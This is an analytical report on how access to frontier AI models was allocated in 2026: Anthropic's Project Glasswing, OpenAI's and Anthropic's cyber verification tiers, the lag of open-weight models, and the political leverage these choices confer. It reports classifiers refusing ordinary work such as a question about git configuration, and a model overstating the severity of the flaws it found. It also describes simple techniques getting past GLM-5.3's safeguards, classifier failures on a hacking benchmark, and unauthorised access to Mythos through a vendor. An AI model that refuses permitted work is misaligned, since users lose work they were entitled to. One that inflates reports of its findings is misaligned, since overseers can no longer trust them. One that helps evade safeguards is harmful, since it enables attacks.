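# Who gets early access to frontier AI systems, and what political power the choice confers

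## What early access to a frontier AI system is and why it is scarce

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) in China. For several years, most paying customers could use a new model about as soon as its developer announced it. In 2026, developers, and at times the US government, began choosing a limited set of users to get some of the strongest models first. Because early access is valuable, whoever chooses those users can gain influence over the people, firms and states that want it.

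Early access means using a system before its developer offers it to the general public. Access is exclusive when others cannot expect to get the system for a long time, if ever. It is preferential when one user gets better terms than another: more computing capacity, a lower price, or fewer safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. These categories overlap. If a bank starts using a model in April and the public gets it in June, the bank has early access. If the public version refuses security work that the bank's version still performs, the bank also has preferential access, which it may keep for years.

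Access to a model also differs from possession of it. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed, or hosted, model keeps the weights private, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, block some of them, raise the price or close a user's account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and gives up most of that control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent because users can remove the safeguards and pass on unmonitored copies. An allocator (whoever decides which users receive access) can therefore threaten to cut off users of a hosted model, but not people who already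 have the weights.

### The stages of release

A new model can pass through five stages, though developers skip some and reorder others.

1. The developer's own staff use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment.
2. Government bodies test it for dangerous capabilities. In the United States this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.
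3. Selected partners receive it by invitation, as about 50 organisations did when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, in April 2026.
4. Verified users receive it after they prove who they are and, often, what they want it for.
5. The public receives it, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights.

Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house rather than release them, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. General release does not always give everyone the same access. In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still reserved the highest level of hacking capability for members of their cyber access programmes, while the models they sold to everyone carried restrictions.

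The developer usually decides who gets early access, but a government can also decide, or, in some proposals, a body set up for the purpose. The possible recipients include security agencies, software makers, operators of critical infrastructure, researchers, ordinary companies and foreign governments. The practice is not limited to American developers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai was giving selected security partners access to its model GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, date the model's open-weight release to August as well, so the partners had access at most a few weeks before everyone else.

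### Why access is scarce

Misuse is the reason developers give most often for limiting access. The concern has been most pressing in cybersecurity, where the cases of 2026 involve zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. After finding such a flaw, an attacker must still build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026) notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and that building exploits used to take experts a lot of time. A model that builds them in minutes or hours removes much of the protection that this difficulty provided.

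The same model can also help defenders find and repair flaws. The order of access matters because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Defenders who get access first can repair flaws before attackers learn of them, but if everyone gets access on the same day, the two sides race. Anton Leicht points out in *Cut Off* (2026) that there is also a third interest, since an intelligence agency that holds a stock of zero-days would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before the makers publish repairs.

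Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that access would be scarce even without the danger of misuse, because computing capacity is short. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company like Microsoft gains from every extra customer anywhere in the world. But an AI model must compute each answer afresh, on chips that another customer could have used. Leicht cites Anthropic's search for spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including a deal with its rival xAI. During such a shortage, an AI company gains less than usual from another willing buyer, and Leicht expects calls to serve American firms first.

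Developers also fear distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's outputs. The rival sends the original model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It gets part of the capability without paying for the research. Leicht writes that, according to multiple reports, distillation accounts for part of the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek. A company that has only those few months to earn back its research costs has good reason to check customers' identities and refuse some of them. How many it needs to refuse is open to dispute, and Leicht reports that many employees of frontier developers think better monitoring and usage rules would solve the problem.

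These worries lead to different lists of recipients. An allocator concerned with misuse would choose careful defenders, wherever they are. One that is short of chips would choose whoever pays most or uses the capacity best, and one that fears distillation would shut out competitors and perhaps whole countries. Outsiders can't easily tell which worry led to a given list, and an allocator with a political motive can cite any of them. Leicht expects that once the US government has a formal role in controlling access for security reasons, it will at some point use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes.

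The main reply to Leicht is that this kind of scarcity does not last. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) gives figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. By those figures, the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in the three years to July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. The security writer Tom Uren states the argument's conclusion in the title of his June 2026 piece, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

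Leicht answers that falling prices apply to last year's capability. Mythos-level ability may well be cheap in a year, but the successor to Mythos will not be, and the best available model has grown more expensive over time. That seems right, but how much it matters depends on the user. The argument holds for users such as a bank whose attackers have a better model than it does, because the bank can lose a great deal in a week. It is weaker for everyone else. A school that wants a tutoring program, for example, loses little by waiting a year.

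Publishing a model's weights also widens access less than it seems to. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that the files for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of the summer, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips. Most people who download it cannot run it themselves and have to rent it from a hosting company, so they are still customers, although they have several suppliers to choose from.

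### What a head start is worth

A head start is the time between when one user gets access to a capability and when rivals or attackers do. Its value depends on how long it lasts, how many rivals share it, and whether its gains remain after the others catch up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accounting firm is the only one in its market with a new model. The model lets it win 100 customers a month from competitors, and each customer brings in $1,000 of profit a month, starting in the month they join. After four months the competitors get the model too, and the firm stops winning customers from them. Its extra profit over those months is $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, or $1 million in total. If half of its 400 new customers stay for another two years, they bring in $4.8 million more. The table changes one condition at a time, with new customers divided equally among any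 firms that share the head start.

| Case | Profit during the head start | Profit in the two years after | Total for one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months, one firm, half the customers stay | $1.0 million | $4.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Two months, one firm, half stay | $0.3 million | $2.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Four months, five firms share, half stay | $0.2 million | $0.96 million | $1.16 million |
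| Four months, one firm, none stay | $1.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million |

With these numbers, most of the value comes after the head start ends, so a short lead can be worth a lot to a firm whose customers rarely switch. The example also shows why a recipient might lobby to keep the list of recipients short.

Early access works differently in security, where the rival is the attacker. A bank loses nothing when another bank repairs the same flaw, and may gain if the two exchange data. But giving more organizations access raises the risk of a leak. According to Just Security, at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

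Whether defenders' gains last depends on how fast repairs reach people's computers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the company's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once a repair is installed, an attacker who later gets a similar model can no longer use it to exploit that flaw. Until then, a published repair can help attackers find the flaw. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Just Security estimates that repairs are usually installed weeks to months after their release, a delay that can use up much of a head start.

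A developer that uses its best model to build the next one may widen its lead, a "winner takes all" dynamic that Stix and colleagues describe.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough measure of how long a head start can last, because developers can no longer control who gets a capability once weights that provide it are published. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent figure. It takes the best open-weight model's score on a composite index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November,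 and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Epoch AI instead averages the gap over time. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was statistically indistinguishable from it. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

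The lag appears to be somewhat longer for hacking ability. In mid-2026 AISI ran models through 70 short security tasks and through simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the simulated attack. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had since made. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so Uren's verdict in June was premature.

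It looked better by the autumn. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI also found the model to be a capable attacker in independent experiments with Firefox. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If he counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, those models predate Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 is less similar to Mythos than Anthropic suggests.

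The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares the two and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka's count also starts when a closed model becomes publicly available, so it leaves out the time when staff, agencies and partners already had it. If a partner gets access two months before general release, and open-weight models are three months behind the public version, the partner is five months ahead of anyone who relies on open weights.

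## Project Glasswing: a developer invites its first users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to members of a new programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside organisations named as launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

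*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, gives the reasons. Over a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and it wanted the makers of the most important software to fix their flaws first.

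Some security experts doubted that the model was so unusual. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes a test by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, in which eight much smaller models detected a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. The security technologist Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results are evidence against that claim. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

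Fort's result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns finding flaws, while the main danger of a public release was the model's ability to build exploits. If smaller models could already find many of the same flaws, defenders without Mythos were less helpless than the publicity made them seem.

### The terms of access

Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The expected tasks included penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws.

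Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. An even split among about 50 organisations would have given each $2 million. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, a job that reads 10 million tokens of code and writes 1 million tokens of analysis costs $375. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, it asked partners to share information and good practice with each other as far as they were able. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons learned and any repairs it could disclose.

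These terms suited Anthropic's business as well as its stated purpose. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* points to the scarcity and the premium price, and notes that in February 2019 OpenAI described its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, then released the largest version that November. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run cloud services through which members could buy access to Mythos. All three would belong on any list of companies with critical software as well as on a list drawn up for sales, so their inclusion doesn't show that Anthropic chose them for commercial reasons.

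### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic never published formal criteria, but its announcements describe the organisations it wanted. In April it sought owners of "foundational systems" that together account for a very large share of the software open to attack. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a second, larger group on 2 June, says that every partner maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

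Other considerations also affected who was chosen. The June group added members from industries that had few until then, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Its members came from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model, presumably because a careless member could let it leak.

The 100-million threshold favours companies that supply software to others. An attack on the systems of one hospital with 300,000 patients would fall far below it, but an attack on record-keeping software used by 500 such hospitals could affect 150 million people. Many of the June members were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations depend on. The hospital would benefit when its supplier repaired the shared software, but it would get no help with programs its own staff had written.

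Outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate. Anthropic did not explain what it means for an attack to "affect" someone, so a bank customer who can't log in for an hour might count the same as a patient whose operation is delayed. The estimate applied only to most partners, so Anthropic must have chosen some on other grounds. It did not publish a full list of members, a scoring rule or a procedure for appealing a refusal.

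CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the June group included Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company. Both fit the description of a vendor that many organisations depend on. Both also have competitors, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a rival with the same reach applied and was turned down.

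One reasonable argument for keeping the list secret is that publishing it would show hackers who want the model which companies to attack, although Anthropic had already named eleven of the most prominent members. Justin Beals, head of the cybersecurity start-up Strike Graph, accepts in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) that members become valuable targets. He approves of a controlled release but wants outsiders to be able to verify how it works. The two positions are partly compatible, because Anthropic could have published the rule it used to rank applicants and its reasons for refusing them without naming any members.

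### From 50 organisations to 200

In April Anthropic planned its first expansion of the programme, from about 50 organisations to about 120. At the end of the month an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed the plan. According to The Next Web, the official said that more users meant more risk of misuse, and that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve them without slowing the service for federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA).

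A breach on launch day gave the first reason some support. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos through the Anthropic vendor mentioned earlier. Every new member adds employees and contractors through whom outsiders could get in. But a short list is only a partial defence, since Anthropic's own suppliers also handled the model.

The second reason shows that the government was objecting partly as a customer. The NSA already had the model, and new members would compete with it for the same chips, so the agency would have benefited from a short list even if there had been no danger of misuse.

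The White House issued no order. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a personal newsletter, notes that the objection had no basis in statute but Anthropic still held back, and attributes this to the company's wider dependence on the government's goodwill. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the two were in court over the label. The newsletter's explanation is plausible, but Anthropic declined to comment and may have had its own doubts about capacity.

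Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes for access. The lobbying is some of the best evidence in this case that control over access confers power. Anthropic had not published a threshold that a company could try to meet by sending in figures about its users, so applicants had to win over the people who made the decision and had reason to stay on good terms with them.

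On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. It said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The government's objection appears to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks, but Anthropic did not say what had changed the government's mind or whether officials had influenced the choice of members. The Financial Times reported that the new members included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, although The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* described ENISA's terms as still under negotiation.

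A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic ended the members' exclusive access to its Mythos-class technology by releasing a version of it, Fable 5, to the general public. Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Glasswing members kept an advantage because they could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that existing members moved into the highest tier without needing new approval for the models they already used.

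### What the members found and how much they fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

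The October figures were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in partners' systems from April to July, and 5,500 more from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total had so far been rated high or critical.

The partners' figure comes from a survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that only 33 organisations supplied data, about a sixth of the membership. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which is roughly what it would be if the other members found as many flaws on average as the respondents did. That may be too generous, because organisations that found thousands of flaws had more reason to respond than those that barely used the model.

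The record on repairs is much weaker. Anthropic tracks the open-source part of the work on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The table shows both alongside the total from October.

| Period | Software covered | Flaws | Fixes | Fixes as a share of flaws | Source |
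|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 22 May | Open-source projects | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% | Coopersmith |
| To 2 November | Open-source projects | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% | Anthropic |
| April to July for partners, to October for Anthropic's scans | Partners' systems and open-source projects | About 134,500 found | Over 9,300 patches | 7% | Punto Informatico |

The last row is approximate, because one patch can repair several flaws.

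In May Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of fixes. The people who maintain open-source projects had had little time, since the usual period between reporting a flaw and publishing it is 90 days. Some maintainers had repaired flaws without announcing it. Many were volunteers who could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The first explanation is now much weaker. By late August the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes on the November dashboard were for those early reports, more than 60 percent of the reports would still have been open. Overloaded maintainers are the more likely cause. Anthropic's own review process has the same problem. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code, and outside security firms had examined only 6,376 of them.

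Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, tried to check the figures against the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws about five months into the programme, when the dashboard figure was 421. The gap had widened by November, when Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, put Garrity's latest count at 217. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the count.

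Garrity also found that the model overstated the severity of its discoveries. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 percent there. Anthropic's own review in May covered 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6 percent as real but only 62.4 percent as that serious. A headline count of serious flaws in open-source code may therefore need to come down by a third or more before anyone compares it with human work.

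All of these checks concern open-source projects, whose code outsiders can inspect. The partners' much larger totals rest on what the partners told Anthropic. Schneier complained in June that the company withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic had already argued in its May update that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws, but not the number each partner had found and the number it had fixed.

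### Whether the members' repairs protect everyone else

Anthropic defends the short list mainly on the grounds that Glasswing members write software used by billions of people, so repairing their code also protects users outside the programme. Everyone who installs the new version of Firefox, for example, gets all 271 repairs. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since repaired it. By this argument, giving the model to one company with 100 million users does more good than giving it to 1,000 companies with 1,000 users each.

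The argument works best for widely used software that updates itself, and less well for programs an organisation has written for its own use or old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. Just Security names schools, hospitals and utilities among those that cannot afford modern defences or replace old systems. It expects many organisations to move to cloud services run by the few large companies with advanced access. They might well be safer there, but they would depend more on those companies, which would gain customers partly because of Anthropic's choice.

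Some benefits went only to members. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Security vendors in the project could use the model to improve products that compete with those of excluded firms. In a newsletter, the data-services company HaystackID wrote that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool."

Many of the excluded defenders could have done more with the models they already had. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for business customers, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. The comparison with open-source repairs is loose, because these users were fixing their own code, which is quicker than waiting for a volunteer. Still, it suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs often limited defenders more than the lack of Mythos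 did. A small hospital without security engineers would have gained little from an invitation. Uninvited software companies and security firms that had the engineers to use the model probably lost more.

The low repair rate in open-source software is a weak argument for keeping other companies off the list. Scanning more open-source projects sends more reports to the same overloaded volunteers, but a newly admitted company would put its own engineers to work on its own code. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, at a time when its list covered about 200.

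Defenders were also short of time. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. By late September, its researchers believed such models had arrived. A defender that had been waiting for an invitation since April had by then lost most of its time to prepare.

### One company as arbiter, and the precedent of Meltdown and Spectre

Even people who approved of the members objected to how Anthropic chose them. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start but argues that it leaves too much to the judgment of individual companies. European governments asked why a private American company should make decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic counters that somebody had to decide quickly and that no public body existed to do it. In April, it suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over this kind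 of work.

Technology companies had made similar choices before, with less public attention. In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel about flaws in the design of its processors, later known as Meltdown and Spectre, which could let a malicious program read passwords and other protected data. Intel and the other companies involved kept the flaws secret while they prepared fixes. Intel warned selected customers but not the US government. The Wall Street Journal reported that those customers included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The federal office that issues alerts about such flaws learned of them when the news broke in January 2018. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them.

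Intel's reasoning resembled Anthropic's. Both wanted to warn the companies that could repair the most widely used systems, and to keep the group small so that the information stayed secret. Both left out smaller firms. But Intel was sharing knowledge of particular flaws, and its customers' advantage shrank as soon as those flaws became public, so a company on its list had little reason to worry about being dropped later. Anthropic was supplying a tool that kept finding new flaws, and it could extend, upgrade or withdraw each member's access for as long as it ran the service.

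The two companies also treated the government differently. Before the launch, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal networks. Officials could therefore prepare for what the model might do, and they knew early that access was limited. Within three weeks, the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plans to add members.

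## Verification programmes: users apply and are sorted into tiers

In a verification programme, the developer publishes a description of the people and organisations it will accept, and those who think they fit apply with evidence of their identity and work. The developer then places them in a tier, a level of access with its own checks and limits. It can still refuse anyone, but applicants know roughly what to send and can reapply with better evidence. Under Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic chose whom to invite, and a company it passed over could do little except lobby.

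OpenAI and Anthropic both ran verification programmes for cybersecurity in 2026. Members mainly get weaker safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, programs separate from the model that scan users' requests. A criminal and a penetration tester may type the same words, so a classifier with no information about the user has to block both or neither. Classifiers also make plain mistakes. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Anthropic's programming tool about new configuration options in git, the standard software for tracking changes to code. The tool refused, and the error message pointed to an application form.

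### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, and a few organisations received more permissive models. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), individuals verify themselves online, while companies apply through their OpenAI account representative.

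The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also check compiled programs for flaws or malicious code without the source code. OpenAI offered it only in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads like a criticism of Glasswing, although OpenAI did not name its rival. The principle fits the lower tiers, where an automated check can admit thousands of people, but it fits GPT-5.4-Cyber less well because members had to request that model and OpenAI decided who got it.

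By May there were three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for affected versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, wrote a program to do so and tested it by breaking into a local server.

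At that stage, the top tier mainly gave members fewer restrictions rather than a more capable model. OpenAI said it had not designed the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and it recommended the ordinary model with verified access for most security teams. Even verified users could not get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. From June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection, since a stolen account would give a thief the same permissions.

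Later that month, GPT-5.5-Cyber became more capable than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. OpenAI also launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. These customers can benefit without applying, but they have to buy from a company that OpenAI has approved.

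Some of the largest firms had access to both developers' restricted models. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner, told CyberScoop that it had also tested GPT-5.5-Cyber through Trusted Access.

In September OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability under its own risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through Daybreak.

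### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic opened its own Cyber Verification Program in April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. At first the programme relaxed safeguards only on the company's less powerful models, while Mythos went to Glasswing members. When Opus 5 was released in July, any user could have it search source code for flaws, but its classifiers blocked penetration testing and exploit writing, according to SecurityWeek. Verified users got a version with looser limits.

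On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes and gave every tier access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1. By early December it had added Mythos 5.2. Glasswing members had a model that others lacked, whereas the new programme's tiers differ in how much the safeguards allow. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in December, with Help Net Security's account of the launch.

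| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams, including government ones | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
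| Work it allows | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Also penetration testing and writing exploits | Also attack tests on critical systems and research into the most severe techniques |
| What classifiers still block | Most offensive work | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems and other acts that could cause physical harm or mass disruption | The least of any tier |
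| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer in December because of demand | None |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Reviews every new applicant together with Anthropic |

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a vaccine laboratory whose questions trigger the biology filters gains nothing by joining.

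Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An organisation applying for Defense Access must describe its security work, prove its identity and attest to basic precautions. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can submit one of several proofs, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a sample of recent work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Applicants who fall short of the tier they want can receive a lower one while they wait.

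These rules cover many users whom Glasswing's 100-million-person threshold would have excluded. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish reprint of part of the announcement, lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among those eligible for Defense Access. A regional hospital can apply based on its own security work, however few people depend on its code.

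In October, after Anthropic had published rules for everyone else, former Glasswing members invited in April still had an advantage because they needed no new review for the models they already used. New applicants to the Specialized tier have to show that they have authority to test critical systems and that Red Team Access is too restrictive for their work.

### A test of the safeguards

Anthropic tested the safeguards by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage hacking operation. The model attempted each challenge five times, for 50 trials per setting.

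| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No membership | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time with no safeguards at all, a setting that stood in for Specialized Access. The Red Team figure is 68 percent, so on this test the safeguards did not hinder members of that tier at all. (A success rate of 67.6 percent cannot come from 50 pass-or-fail trials, so Anthropic must have run a different number in that setting or scored them differently.)

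The result for people outside the programme is reassuring, since no trial got past the first prompt. The classifiers were less reliable under Defense Access, where they failed to stop four trials, all of which ended in a completed operation. With so few trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent, and even that range assumes that five attempts at the same challenge are independent. A determined attacker might do better than the benchmark's prompts by disguising the job or splitting it into requests that look harmless. The test also doesn't measure how often the classifiers block honest work, which Anthropic warns approved members still happens.

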